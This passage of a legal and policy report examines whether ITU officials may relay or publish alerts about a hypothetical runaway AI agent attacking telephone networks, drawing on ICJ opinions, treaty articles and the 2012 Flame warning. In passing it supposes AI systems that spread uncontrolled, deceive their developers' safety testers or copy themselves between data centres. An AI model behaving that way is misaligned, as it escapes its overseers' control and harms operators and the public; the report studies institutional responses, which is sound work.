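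Seeking unanimity could weaken a notice as well as delay it. The inspectors worried that it could produce decisions on the lowest common denominator. A notice would then probably lose the detail that recipients most needed, such as the name of the AI agent. The officials interviewed in 2015 replied that they worked well together and that deciding this way gave more mature results. But three of the five posts will have new holders early in 2027, and the next team may not work together as well.

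### Independent judgement on the Radio Regulations Board

ITU member states have allowed one group, the members of the Radio Regulations Board, to make technical judgements free of government instructions. Under Nos. 93 to 100 of the Constitution, Board members must have practical experience of assigning and using frequencies. They serve as "custodians of an international public trust" and must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own country's administration.

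The Board's members may not take instructions from companies or private persons either. For the Secretary-General and the directors, Article 27 rules out instructions from governments and "any other authority outside the Union". It is very unlikely that the clause was meant to let officials take instructions from companies, though a lawyer for an AI developer might argue that a company is not an authority.

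The Board is independent, but its mandate is narrow. Governments may comment on its rules, and if they continue to disagree, the matter goes to the next world radiocommunication conference. Any additional duties must concern the assignment and use of frequencies. They must also come from the Radio Regulations and from a conference, or from the Council with the consent of a majority of member states. The Board also does not sit continuously. In 2014 it met for 15 days, according to Tarasov and Achamkulangare.

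The Secretary-General works all year and coordinates the activities of the whole organisation, but no comparable clause in the Constitution lets her make findings. The members evidently knew how to grant a power to judge dangers, so the omission counts against reading that power into her general duties. The omission matters less for a notice, which contains no judgement about the danger.

### The argument for a notice

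The best case for letting the Secretary-General publish a notice starts from No. 18. It has four premises:

1. The Constitution instructs the ITU to "collect and publish information concerning telecommunication matters".
2. Facts about an AI agent that breaks into telephone networks are information of this kind.
3. The Secretary-General may carry out this task for the ITU.
4. No provision of the Constitution requires the member states to approve each publication.

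If all four are true, and nothing in the Convention or a conference decision contradicts them, she may publish the notice without asking anyone.

The first premise is true because No. 18 is on the list of things the Union "shall in particular" do to achieve its purposes, which makes collecting and publishing information a duty as well as a permission. The fourth is also true. When the drafters of the Constitution wanted governments to approve something, they generally specified the majority required, such as the two-thirds needed to call an extraordinary Plenipotentiary Conference. The second and third premises need more defence, and a sceptical government would object to the inference drawn from the fourth.

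#### Does silence confer a power?

The sceptic would reply that officials need a legal basis for acting, and that the lack of a prohibition does not provide one. International law supports this up to a point. In an advisory opinion requested by the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Court of Justice (1996) explained that international organisations, unlike states, have no general competence. They have the powers that states give them for particular purposes, a rule the Court called the principle of speciality.

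The International Court of Justice also accepts that some powers are implied. In its leading case on this, *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the General Assembly had asked whether the UN could bring an international claim against a state responsible for injuries to one of its agents. The UN Charter did not expressly grant this power. The Court held that the UN nevertheless had powers conferred on it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties", and that bringing such claims was one of them.

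Part of their reasoning fits the ITU rather well. They observed that the UN could not work effectively if fifty-eight or more foreign offices had to act together each time. The ITU could hardly publish any information if all 194 member states had to agree to every item.

The American judge Green Hackworth dissented in part. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949), he accepted that the UN could claim for damage to itself, but not on behalf of an injured employee. "Powers not expressed cannot freely be implied," he wrote. An implied power had to be necessary for exercising one that the members had expressly granted. He saw no such need here, because the employee's own government could bring the claim in the usual way.

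A government could likewise object that national cybersecurity agencies can already warn one another about AI, so nobody needs an alert from the ITU. This objection is strong against a warning but weaker against a notice, because the power to publish information is express and the Secretary-General would not have to show that only the ITU could send the message. Even on Hackworth's stricter test, a body that must publish information needs somebody to decide what to publish and when.

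The 1996 opinion also helps the Secretary-General in another way. The judges quoted an older ruling on the European Commission of the Danube, an international body with a special purpose. The Commission had only the functions that its statute gave it, but it had "power to exercise these functions to their full extent" unless the statute restricted them. Under this rule, an organisation cannot derive a function from a treaty's silence, but where the treaty creates a function, as No. 18 does, the absence of further conditions favours the organisation.

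#### May the Secretary-General act for the ITU?

The third premise is the weakest. The Court's opinions concern what an organisation may do, but they do not settle which of its officials may do it. In the 1949 case, the General Assembly had told the UN Secretary-General to prepare proposals based on the Court's answer and submit them to its next regular session. The members therefore intended to discuss how he would use the power even if the Court found that the UN had it. The judges also described an agent of the UN as someone whom one of its organs has charged with carrying out, or helping to carry out, a function. The sceptic can fairly ask which organ of the ITU has charged the Secretary-General with publishing facts about AI incidents.

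No. 18 lists tasks for the Union as a whole, including making regulations and adopting resolutions, which only conferences and similar bodies can do. It does not assign each task to a particular body or official, so the reader has to look elsewhere to find out who does what.

Publishing appears to be ordinary staff work that the ITU does without consulting governments. Under No. 149, the Coordination Committee advises the Secretary-General on public information, which would make little sense if she could not issue any. Tarasov and Achamkulangare found a department for conferences and publications in the General Secretariat. They also listed a publications policy committee that reported to the Secretary-General and was based on a service order, a type of internal instruction.

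The Constitution expressly requires the Secretary-General to tell the members about certain things, including proposed amendments, ratifications and a state's decision to leave. These requirements are probably meant to ensure that no government misses a change in its legal position, rather than to limit what else she may send. A sceptic could argue that they would be unnecessary if she could already write to the members about anything. But if she could send only what is listed, much of the secretariat's routine correspondence would need some other justification.

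On balance, the third premise holds for the kind of information that staff already publish, but it weakens as the information becomes more damaging to a particular state or company. Nobody asks who authorised ITU staff to publish statistics on mobile subscriptions, but people would ask within hours who had authorised a notice naming a leading developer's AI agent as the source of an attack.

#### Is an AI incident a telecommunication matter?

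The Constitution defines telecommunication broadly. No. 1012 covers any transmission, emission or reception of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. ("Intelligence" here means information, not AI.) Almost every AI incident involves a transmission, because people usually reach AI systems over a network.

If that were enough, the ITU could also publish notices about bank fraud, libel and medical errors whenever they involved an email. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion is the best guide to the limits of this reasoning. The WHO had asked whether a state would break international law by using nuclear weapons, given their effects on health and the environment. The Court declined to answer, by eleven votes to three, because the question did not arise within the scope of the WHO's activities.

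The judges went through the 22 functions listed in the WHO's constitution, the last of which is "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective" of the organisation. They accepted that the WHO could deal with the effects of nuclear weapons on health and take preventive measures to protect populations. But those effects would be the same whether or not using the weapons was legal, so the WHO did not need to know about legality to do its job. Questions about force and armaments belonged to the UN itself. The judges reasoned that if an agency could take up any subject that affected its objectives, the idea of a specialized agency would mean very little.

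For the ITU, the equivalent of effects on health is effects on telecommunications. In the invented case, a notice could report that four operators had suffered intrusions, which systems had failed and whether emergency calls were getting through. It would not be the ITU's role to announce that the developer had broken the law. If a government had deliberately released the agent, the ITU should leave it to the UN to decide whether this was an armed attack.

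The same test excludes many of the incidents that worry AI researchers most. If an AI system helped someone design a pathogen, it would have sent its answers over a network, but the danger would come from the pathogen, and the WHO would be the obvious agency to deal with it. An AI system that deceived its developer's safety testers inside a laboratory would not be a telecommunication matter. Lawyers could disagree about whether the test covers a system that copied itself from one data centre to another, because the system would travel by telecommunication but would not necessarily damage any network.

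The Court takes an organisation's practice into account when it interprets the founding treaty. However, it refused to treat the WHO's reports on the health effects of nuclear war as a practice of assessing legality. By the same reasoning, the ITU's AI standards and courses show that members accept that kind of work, but not that they accept urgent alerts. Earlier warnings by ITU staff about attacks on networks, if there were any, would be stronger evidence that the remit covers alerts.

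A resolution could not fully solve the problem either. The judges pointed out that a majority may follow every rule of procedure and still adopt something beyond the organisation's powers. If delegates in Doha had instructed staff to issue alerts about AI systems of every kind, the instruction would have been clearly within those powers for alerts about telephone networks, but open to challenge for alerts about pathogens.

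A government that objected to a notice could not easily get a ruling before it went out. The International Court of Justice has accepted that each organ must, at least in the first place, determine its own jurisdiction, so the ITU's lawyers would be the first to decide whether the staff could send the notice. An advisory opinion from the Court would come too late. The opinion the UN received in 1949 took a little over four months, and the WHO waited more than three years for its answer. A specialized agency also needs the General Assembly's authorisation to request an opinion. An opinion could be useful for settling the staff's powers before an emergency.

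### What the officials could send

If the cybersecurity agency asked the ITU to relay its message, the Secretary-General could almost certainly do so, because the ITU would add no assessment of its own and the Constitution already requires states to notify each other through her when they suspend international telecommunication services. A Bureau director could probably forward a message about their Sector's work, although the authority would have to come from the Convention or established practice.

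The Secretary-General could probably publish a **notice** too, if it described only what had happened to the networks. She should sign it herself, since her authority is easier to show than a director's. The safest text would attribute each fact, including the identification of the AI agent, to the operators that reported it. She would be wise to consult the Coordination Committee first, but under the Constitution she would not need its consent.

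The language requirement could cause a minor difficulty. No. 172 provides for the ITU to publish its documents in equivalent versions in all its official languages, in accordance with the Plenipotentiary Conference's decisions. On a strict reading, she should not publish in English alone. But the secretariat had already published its August assessment of the Doha conference in English first, and doing so with an urgent notice would be easier to justify.

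It is doubtful that the Secretary-General or a Bureau director may issue a **warning** on their own authority. The Constitution gives the work of adopting technical recommendations to the Sectors, where governments take part, and nothing in it lets the Secretary-General tell operators to disconnect their equipment. Members have also shown that they will grant her emergency powers explicitly when they want her to have them, as when the Council authorised her to cancel the Doha conference. The ITU's own competence is a lesser obstacle. If the WHO may take preventive measures against the health effects of nuclear weapons, the ITU can plausibly warn people about a threat to telephone networks, and No. 18 also requires it to "formulate recommendations and opinions".

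The Secretary-General might still issue an alert. If the agent were spreading further every hour and the operators' engineers all recommended disconnecting it, she would have a reasonable defence for repeating their advice, and few governments would want to object publicly. But she would be taking a personal risk on an uncertain legal basis, and it would be unwise to design an alert system that depended on her willingness to do so. A Bureau director would have an even weaker case for issuing an alert outside the Sector's established work.

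None of the five officials can make a declaration that creates duties for member states or operators. The 1949 opinion let the UN bring claims over duties that states already owed to it, but did not let the UN create new ones. If an ITU official declared an AI emergency today, no duties would follow, because member states have not agreed to any. Operators could treat the declaration as a strong warning or ignore it.

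## Can the ITU pass one government's warning to the others without approval?

The ITU can pass on a government's warning without approval, and in one case it must. When a member state suspends international telecommunication services, the Secretary-General has to tell all the others immediately, without a vote. No treaty provision creates the same duty for warnings about AI, but the existing duty would apply if a government cut foreign links to contain an AI agent. The Secretary-General is almost certainly allowed to relay other messages from governments, but she doesn't have to. Delays are more likely to come from governments failing to report and from the difficulty of getting a message to the right person than from a need for approval.

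### Notices of suspended service

Article 35 of the ITU Constitution (No. 182) lets each member state suspend international service, wholly or in part, if it immediately notifies every other member state "through the Secretary-General". Article 9 of ITU's *International Telecommunication Regulations (Dubai, 2012)* (2013), part of the third layer of ITU treaty law, covers her role. The state tells her when it suspends the service and when conditions return to normal, and she "shall immediately bring such information to the attention of all other Member States" by the most appropriate means of communication.

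This wording leaves her almost no discretion. She can't withhold a notice because she thinks the suspension is unlawful, and she doesn't need to consult the Council. The rule works like a standing authorization, but it also obliges her to act.

Article 35 is a narrow precedent for AI alerts. The sender must be a state, and it reports only its own actions, so staff don't have to judge whether the news is true or important. A cybersecurity agency's message about a runaway AI agent, however, would contain claims about other people's networks, and perhaps about another country's company. Members have not agreed in Article 35 that the ITU should circulate such claims automatically.

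The two kinds of message could overlap, however. Article 35 also covers suspending service with particular countries or for particular kinds of traffic. Suppose the government in the invented case ordered its telephone companies to drop all traffic from the countries where the agent was active. It would have to notify the other members immediately through Doreen Bogdan-Martin, and she would have to pass the notice on. Article 35 doesn't require the notice to give reasons, but a government that wanted to warn the others could add two lines about the agent, and it would be odd for ITU staff to cut them. This may be the fastest route for an AI alert under the current treaties, but it is open only to a government that is prepared to cut off some of its own traffic.

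A government that wanted to keep quiet could use Article 34 instead. No. 181 lets it cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to the security of the state, and does not require it to notify anyone. The government could plausibly rely on No. 181 if it blocked only the agent's own connections.

The Regulations have two versions, from 1988 and 2012, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany did not sign the later one in Dubai. This hardly matters for suspension notices, because the duty to relay them is practically identical in both versions. But some members would like to drop this duty. According to ITU's *Report of the Fourth Virtual Meeting of the Expert Group* (2021), some thought it useful for coordination, while others called it superfluous or a repetition of the Constitution and the Convention.

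Hill (2023), in *Art. 9*, a paper for a later expert group on the Regulations, identified the overlapping provisions as No. 18 and Article 35 of the Constitution and Nos. 98 and 99 of the Convention. He proposed that members consider removing one set or the other. His paper cites the Convention's provisions only by number, so this report cannot give their exact terms. The overlap suggests that the Secretary-General would keep some duty to pass on these notices if members abolished the Regulations. Article 35 would make little sense if she were free to ignore a notice that states must send through her.

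Members could add a similar duty for AI incidents to the Regulations, but they have long disagreed about whether to revise them. ITU (2025), a draft report from an expert group's chair, recorded that some members wanted to revise the Regulations to take account of AI and cybersecurity, while others considered a treaty too inflexible for new technology.

### Circulars and the Operational Bulletin

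The Regulations don't prescribe a channel for suspension notices, and the ITU has several. One is the Operational Bulletin, which comes out twice a month and mostly covers telephone numbering, mobile network codes and similar matters. The issue of 1 July 2026 has a section called "Service Restrictions", which would be a natural place for a suspension notice. That section starts on the same page as the next item, so it was short.

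The Bulletin is far too slow for an alert. The cover of each issue gives the date by which the information in it had arrived. That date was 12 days before publication for the issue of 1 September 2025 (ITU, 2025), 15 days for the issue of 15 May 2026 (ITU, 2026), 17 days for the 1 June issue and 16 days for the 1 July issue. A notice that arrived just after one of these dates would wait about a month to be published. On this schedule, a report that reached Geneva on 7 December 2026 would miss the mid-December issue and appear around 1 January 2027.

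The ITU has another periodical for formal business between governments. ITU's *Notification Issue No. 1700* (2026) carried Bahrain's withdrawal of several declarations it had attached to ITU treaties. The issue is dated only "March 2026", which is precise enough for a formal notice of this kind.

That leaves circular letters to all the members. Staff took three days to send the one about the August 2026 session, but nothing required them to hurry. An email to the same addresses could go out within minutes of a decision to send it. If the Secretary-General put a suspension notice only in the Bulletin, she would find it hard to argue that she had informed the members "immediately". There seem to be no public figures on how quickly the ITU has circulated such notices.

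### Do governments send the notices?

A duty to relay warnings is of little use if governments don't report, and internet shutdowns are the best available test of whether they do. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) report *Internet shutdowns* (2022) cites 931 shutdowns in 74 countries between 2016 and 2021, recorded by a coalition of civil society groups. Twelve of those countries had more than ten each. The law firm Hogan Lovells' analysis, also titled *Internet shutdowns*, cites a count of at least 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

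Many of these shutdowns would not have required a notice, because Article 35 is about international service. Some affected a single town or blocked a social media site. But even if only half of the 2024 shutdowns came under Article 35, the Secretary-General should have received almost three notices a week.

No public count of the notices appears to exist, so the compliance rate cannot be calculated. Indirect evidence suggests it is low. OHCHR found that authorities often publish nothing about a shutdown, refuse to acknowledge it or deny having ordered it. A government that denies a shutdown to its own citizens is unlikely to report it to 193 other governments.

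Iran's internet shutdowns in 2026 were a large test of the ITU's notice requirement. On 8 January the authorities imposed a nationwide blackout during protests, and connectivity to the global internet fell by about 98 per cent within 84 hours. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (2026), a report by the digital rights group Access Now, calls it one of the most comprehensive and prolonged national blackouts the country has had. The authorities cut connections again on 4 March. Iran cited the ITU's articles on stopping and suspending telecommunications as a justification, but Hogan Lovells found it unclear whether Iran had notified the other states, as Article 35 requires. If lawyers writing about one of the year's most conspicuous shutdowns couldn't establish whether Iran had given notice, the system is not working as a public source of warnings, though governments may receive them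 privately.

This record may be too pessimistic a guide to AI incidents. A government whose networks are under attack wants help from abroad, unlike one that is hiding its treatment of protesters. But if a national champion had built the runaway agent, or a state-owned operator had let it loose, the government might well try to hide the incident.

Relaying without judgement also has a disadvantage, because an organisation that circulates an internet shutdown notice without comment can look as if it accepts the shutdown. In 2021 Clément Voule, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, asked the ITU to clarify that Articles 34 and 35 never authorise internet shutdowns. OHCHR later suggested that member states might revise the two articles to align them with human rights law.

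Governments could misuse an AI relay in a similar way. After the 2026 blackout, Iran's ambassador reportedly wrote to Bogdan-Martin to demand "immediate and concrete action" against Starlink, the satellite service that some Iranians were using to get around the blackout. A government in that position might ask her to circulate a warning that a foreign company's AI system was attacking its networks. Relaying every warning would mean spreading a false accusation to 194 capitals, but refusing this one would require her to judge the danger, which a relay is supposed to avoid. Putting the sender's name at the top would show who was responsible for the claim, but the company would still be angry with the ITU.

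### Infringements and safety of life

Two other articles of the Constitution look relevant to AI alerts, but neither adds much to the Secretary-General's power to relay them.

Under Article 39, member states undertake to inform and, where appropriate, assist one another when someone infringes the ITU's treaties. A government could use this to report the runaway agent if it could name a provision that had been breached. Article 38, for example, requires states to safeguard international telecommunication channels and installations within their jurisdiction (No. 188). The government would then have to allege that another state had failed to do so, a serious accusation on the first day of an incident, when nobody may know where the agent came from. States can write to each other directly. Article 39 doesn't mention the Secretary-General, so she has no express duty to help if they ask her.

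Article 40 gives "absolute priority" to messages about the safety of life, wherever the danger arises, and to exceptionally urgent epidemiological messages from the World Health Organization. It doesn't mention AI, but a safety-of-life message qualifies because of its subject, regardless of who sends it or what caused the danger. A message that the agent had disabled emergency calls in a city would therefore have a good claim to priority, but a message that it had stolen billing records would not.

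This priority governs how networks handle a message once it has been sent, but doesn't authorise anyone to send one. It would save little time when networks are working normally, because email already arrives in seconds. It could matter if the agent had congested or damaged the networks carrying the alert, although the 2012 Regulations provide for priority only "where technically practicable".

Under Article 41, government messages come next in priority if the sender requests it. The ITU Regulations of 2012 define these as messages from heads of state and government, ministers, military commanders, diplomats, the UN Secretary-General and a few other UN bodies and officials. The list doesn't include the ITU Secretary-General. An ambassador's request to relay a warning would therefore qualify for government priority, but the ITU Secretary-General's circular to the members would apparently get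 priority only if it qualified as a safety-of-life message.

### The ITU's part in Early Warnings for All

The ITU already helps deliver urgent warnings through Early Warnings for All, a programme the UN Secretary-General launched in 2022 to protect everyone on Earth with a system that warns of many kinds of hazard. The ITU leads the programme's work on getting warnings to people. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction leads on knowledge of the risks, the World Meteorological Organization on detection and forecasting, and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies on preparedness and response.

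The ITU's job is to help national authorities send warnings. Its *Report on activities related to Climate Change Monitoring & Adaptation* (2026), written by the Development Bureau for its advisory group, counts more than 125 activities in 33 countries. They include 33 assessments of gaps in national capacity, 27 national roadmaps, 15 feasibility studies for warnings by mobile phone and 11 training courses. The activities the Bureau describes do not include sending alerts. When a flood threatens a town, the national authorities decide whether to warn its residents, though the ITU may have helped them choose the equipment.

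Much of this work concerns cell broadcast, which sends a message to every mobile phone in an area. Only 37 countries use it. Cell broadcast would be a good way for a national authority to tell the public that an AI agent had knocked out emergency calls, if the mobile network still worked, but it would not help the ITU reach a ministry in another country.

As part of the programme, the ITU also promotes the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard digital format for sending the same warning through different channels. Its Standardization Sector has adopted the protocol as Recommendation X.1303. Experts who wanted a common format for AI alerts between governments could start from this one and save some of the months that a new standard takes.

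The programme's AI-powered map of mobile coverage shows 11 types of hazard, all of them natural. ITU's *AI for Early Warnings for All Group*, a web page about the group that coordinates this work, discusses bias, loss of privacy and unreliability, but as risks of using AI in warning systems. The ITU also relies on others in the programme to identify the danger. Meteorologists can do this for storms, but the programme provides no equivalent for a runaway AI agent, so the ITU would have to rely on whichever government happened to notice it.

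### What could hold up a relay

Suppose the cybersecurity agency sends its message to Geneva at nine on a Friday evening instead of on a Monday. The cover of the ITU Bulletin lists telephone and fax numbers and general mailboxes for the headquarters and two of the Bureaux, but no duty officer or emergency line. The ITU may have unadvertised arrangements for out-of-hours messages, but a sender who had only the Bulletin's contact details couldn't know whether anyone would read the message before Monday morning.

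Staff would then have to check that the message was genuine. Article 47 of the Constitution obliges states to act against false distress and safety signals, so the drafters knew that people fake them. A faked AI alert could itself be an effective attack if it persuaded operators to disconnect healthy systems. Staff could call the agency back on a number already on file, which might take ten minutes. But this agent breaks into telephone companies, so staff might not trust the telephone or email system of the country concerned. The country's diplomats in Geneva could confirm the message in person, which would take another hour or two.

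The alert must also reach someone who can act on it. The ITU's regular correspondents are telecommunication ministries and regulators. Recent issues of the Bulletin carry entries from Armenia's Ministry of High-Tech Industry, the Malta Communications Authority and the Telecommunications Authority Suriname. The officials who handle numbering plans there probably don't defend networks against intruders, so they would have to forward the alert to a national cybersecurity centre. If that centre has already heard from its foreign counterparts, as it may have, the relay adds nothing. The relay would help most in countries whose cybersecurity agencies have few contacts abroad, but ministries in those countries may also take the longest to forward the alert.

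Languages are a smaller problem for a relay than for the ITU's own publications. The six-language rule covers "documents and texts of the Union", and a relayed message is arguably the sender's text, so the ITU could forward it untranslated. But many recipients would not understand a message in Portuguese or Korean. Staff could attach a clearly labelled machine translation and advise recipients to rely on the original. They would need to check the translation, because changing "may spread" to "will spread" would turn the relay into the ITU's own warning.

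Without a decision by the member states, the ITU could register a contact in each country who is reachable at any hour, agree on a way to authenticate messages and hold an exercise twice a year. The Council would have to fund the staff. Without these preparations, relaying a warning could still take longer than a weekend, even if it needs no approval.

### Messages from companies and researchers

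A telephone company can already have information circulated by the ITU if its government agrees. Article 10 of the 2012 ITU Regulations requires the Secretary-General to disseminate administrative, operational and statistical information about international telecommunication services, and operators may send her this information directly when the member state concerned has authorised it. The 1988 version also lets recognised private operators provide information, and doesn't mention case-by-case authorisation.

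A report that intruders had disabled an international exchange would be operational information in the ordinary sense. But under Article 10, the Secretary-General must disseminate such information "on the basis of decisions taken by the Council" or by a competent conference. Members therefore control what she circulates under that article, though they can decide in advance and in general terms. She needs no such decision to pass on a notice of suspended service.

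Most AI developers could not use Article 10. It applies to "authorized operating agencies", meaning companies that a member state has authorised or recognised to provide international telecommunications to the public. The telephone company in the invented case would qualify, but the developer of its AI agent would not unless it also ran a network. Nor would an independent researcher who had found the agent's code on a server. Joining the ITU as a Sector Member would not help, because the Constitution doesn't require the Secretary-General to forward a Sector Member's messages to governments.

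The ITU circulates papers from participants that are not governments. Hill submitted many to the expert group on the Regulations, including one on the use of AI in international telecommunication services. But this channel is unsuitable for alerts because delegates receive the papers as contributions to a meeting, which may decline to consider any that miss the submission deadline, as happened to one of Hill's in 2023.

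Nothing in the Constitution forbids staff to forward a developer's warning. But while only the 194 member states have an established right to address each other, anyone can claim to have found a dangerous AI system. If the ITU agreed to forward warnings from anyone, staff would have to separate the credible reports from the mistaken and malicious ones, and recipients would reasonably assume that any report they received had passed some test. Since the ITU would then be responsible for its selection, it would do better to check the facts and publish a notice under its own name.

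A simpler solution is for the developer or researcher to persuade a government to send the message. Any member state can ask the Secretary-General to relay a message, not only the one where the developer is based, which may have reasons to keep the incident quiet. A researcher who gets no answer from one government can therefore try another. The government that agrees must be willing to take responsibility for the claim, and it will probably want to check it first.

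## Have ITU staff warned governments on their own initiative, and what restrains them?

ITU staff have issued or announced warnings at least four times since 2012, apparently without asking the member states first. The boldest warning was about Flame, a spying program that turned out to be an American and Israeli operation. The treaty protects officials who send such warnings fairly well. But an official who wants a second term needs a nomination from their own government, and the staff depend on outsiders to tell them what a dangerous program does.

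### The Flame warning of May 2012

In spring 2012 an unknown program was deleting data from computers in Iran's oil industry. Brookings' *Russia's Top Cyber Sleuth Foils US Spies, Helps Kremlin Pals*, by the journalist Noah Shachtman, describes how the ITU became involved. The article profiles Eugene Kaspersky, head of the Moscow security company Kaspersky Lab. It says that Hamadoun Touré, then the ITU's Secretary-General, met Kaspersky and one of his researchers in Geneva in May. Touré told them that a virus was erasing information at Iran's oil and gas ministry and asked them to look into it.

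Some details may be wrong, since Kaspersky (2012), in *What Wired Is Not Telling You*, complained of dozens of misquotes, unsourced comments and factual mistakes in the profile. The request itself is not in doubt, because Kaspersky Lab's chief security expert described the findings as the result of "an urgent request from ITU" when the company announced them (Kaspersky Lab, 2012).

The researchers never found the program that Touré had asked about. It was still unidentified when the company published a separate study of the damage, according to Help Net Security's *Kaspersky Lab publishes research about Wiper*. Instead they found Flame, which copied files, took screenshots and could switch on a computer's microphone to record conversations. The company's early count of infected machines was 189 in Iran, 98 in Israel and the Palestinian territories, and 95 in five other countries, according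 to Los Angeles Times' *Russia computer experts who detected Flame malware issue warning* (2012).

Kaspersky Lab announced the discovery of Flame on 28 May. The next day Marco Obiso, the ITU's cybersecurity coordinator, told Reuters that the ITU was about to send its member states a confidential warning. "This is the most serious (cyber) warning we have ever put out," he said in *UN agency plans major warning on Flame virus risk*. The warning would describe Flame as a dangerous espionage tool that could be used against critical infrastructure. He also said that a nation state was probably behind Flame and that the ITU would collect samples to track its spread.

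If Shachtman has the month right, at most 27 days passed between Touré's request and the company's announcement, and Obiso gave his interview a day later. Nearly all of that time went into finding out what the danger was, and hardly any into deciding to issue a warning.

It is less certain that the ITU sent the confidential message. Reuters and Kaspersky Lab both said the ITU was going to send it. A radio report by NPR, the American public broadcaster, which GBH (2012) carried, refers to an alert that the ITU had issued. But that alert calls for global collaboration and has Kaspersky's endorsement, which sounds like the public press release of 31 May. In that release, ITU (2012) quoted Touré as saying that "early warning of new threats is vital", but it gave Flame only a few lines and said more about a trade event in Dubai, with Kaspersky Lab as a partner and Kaspersky himself as a speaker.

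The confidential message, as Obiso described it, was a warning in the full sense, because it assessed a danger and told governments to be on alert. He was right that Flame belonged to a state. On 19 June, three weeks after his interview, the Washington Post confirmed that it was part of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran that had also produced Stuxnet, a worm that wrecked nearly a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Obiso's claim that Flame was a much more serious threat than Stuxnet is harder to defend, because one of Kaspersky Lab's own experts said the week of the interview that the company had not yet worked out whether Flame could destroy anything.

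### Did staff consult the member states?

None of the reports from 2012 mentions a decision by the Council or any other body of member states. The Council was not in session when Obiso gave his interview. According to the ITU, it met five weeks later, from 4 to 12 July. Its members could have voted by letter in May, but nothing suggests that they did. The ITU's spokesman, Paul Conneally, explained the organisation's mandate to McCullagh (2012), in *United Nations views Flame as cybersecurity opportunity*, by citing a 2005 UN summit in Tunisia, where he said world leaders had made the ITU "sole facilitator" for building confidence and security in the use of information technology. If the Council had made a decision the previous week, he would probably have mentioned it.

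A mandate to facilitate is a weak basis for raising an alarm. It was more useful that many governments had already chosen to join a network for news about cyberattacks, even if they had not agreed that ITU staff should decide when to use it. By May 2012, 142 countries had joined the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT), a public-private initiative that worked with the ITU, and staff planned to send the Flame alert through its network. This was also a better channel for the alert than a circular to telecommunication ministries.

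Members did not object afterwards either, at least on the record. ITU's *2012 Session of Council* (2012) lists eleven new resolutions and five new decisions from that July, and none mentions Flame or cyber warnings in its title. In June 2013 the Council discussed a report on the ITU's cybersecurity work. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, then head of strategic planning, presented it, and Obiso, who was still cybersecurity coordinator, also spoke. Many councillors praised the help that countries had received through IMPACT, some asked about IMPACT's relations with other bodies, and the Council "took note". The summary by ITU (2013) does not mention Flame.

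Lawyers could cite this episode to show that ITU practice includes warnings about attacks on computers. The evidence would be stronger if the councillors had discussed the warning and raised no objection, but they may not have brought it up.

It is also unclear how far the staff acted on their own initiative. Obiso told NPR that the ITU had noticed malicious software spreading in the Middle East and asked Kaspersky Lab to investigate. He did not explain how the ITU knew what was happening inside an Iranian ministry. If Iran had asked for help, the investigation was a service to one member state, and the staff acted on their own initiative only in deciding to warn the others.

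### The reaction in the United States

Suspicion fell on the United States and Israel at once, because Flame had hit Iran hardest and Stuxnet had been aimed at the same country. American critics, however, mostly talked about Russia. GBH summarised their case. They said that the ITU had never issued such an alert before, that it often reflected Russian and Chinese interests, and that it had never drawn attention to cyberthreats from either country. (Their first point fits badly with Obiso's words, since he implied that there had been earlier warnings.)

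In *Flame, Russia and the ITU*, the American security researcher Jeffrey Carr (2012) argued that Kaspersky Lab had given Flame more importance than it deserved, and that Russia and the ITU were using it to promote a treaty on cyberwarfare. He pointed out that Kaspersky held licences from the FSB, the Russian security service, for work on state secrets. He also told NPR that the company's analysis was "overblown", which he thought made a political motive more likely.

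Carr had a point about scale, since Obiso was alerting governments all over the world to a program that investigators had found on 382 computers. But other specialists with no connection to Moscow also thought the program remarkable. In *U.N. Warns Member Countries of 'Flame' Cyber-Spying Malware*, Prince (2012) quoted the American company Symantec, which judged the code as complex as Stuxnet's, and a Budapest university laboratory, which thought Flame might have been in use for five years or more. Two US government cybersecurity teams, ICS-CERT and US-CERT (2012), evidently saw some need for a warning too, because in June they advised organisations to update their antivirus software so that it could detect Flame.

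The dispute reached the US Congress that same week, when a House committee held a hearing on the ITU ahead of a conference in Dubai that December, where governments were to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations. A senior State Department official and a member of the Federal Communications Commission expressed alarm about the ITU's ties to the Russian and Chinese governments. According to McCullagh, Democrats and Republicans agreed that the ITU must not gain more control over the Internet. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought a UN agency could reasonably have a role in cybersecurity. "But nobody trusts the ITU," he said. Berin Szoka, of the think tank TechFreedom, called the ITU's statement "posturing".

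Obiso replied, "We are not interested in geopolitics," and said that Kaspersky Lab's nationality had nothing to do with it. He may have been sincere, but the choice of investigator still damaged the warning. The ITU had relied on only one company's analysis, and that company's head was close to the Russian government and about to speak at an ITU event. Opponents could talk about him instead of Flame. Congress also distrusted the ITU for other reasons, so it would be wrong to blame the warning for the split in Dubai, where 152 member states attended and 89 signed the new treaty on the spot (Touré, 2013, *State of the Union Address*).

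### Later warnings

A year after Flame, the ITU prepared to alert all mobile operators to a programming flaw in SIM cards that left up to 750 million phones open to fraud. It had seen evidence from Karsten Nohl, the German code-breaker who found the flaw (l33tdawg, 2013, *Karsten Nohl breaks SIM card encryption*). This is the closest precedent for an independent researcher bringing the ITU evidence about a dangerous AI system. The warning was easier to send than the one about Flame because it concerned telephones and nobody suspected a government of having made the flaw.

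The Radiocommunication Bureau has also warned about interference with satellite navigation. Its staff saw the interference increase from 2019 and raised the risks in 2022 and again at the 2023 world radiocommunication conference, according to ITU's *UN agencies warn of satellite navigation jamming and spoofing* (2025). Jammers drown out the satellite signal, while spoofers broadcast a fake one that can make a ship or aircraft miscalculate its position. So at least one Bureau has been willing to warn about a problem in its own field, though three years after its staff noticed the trend.

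In March 2025 ITU Secretary-General Bogdan-Martin signed a joint statement with the heads of the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), expressing "grave concern" about jamming and spoofing. ITU's *Protect satellite navigation from interference, UN agencies urge* (2025) lists five requests to member states: to protect the navigation frequencies, make the systems that rely on them more resilient, keep enough conventional navigation equipment as a backup, improve cooperation between their authorities, and report interference to bodies including the Radiocommunication Bureau.

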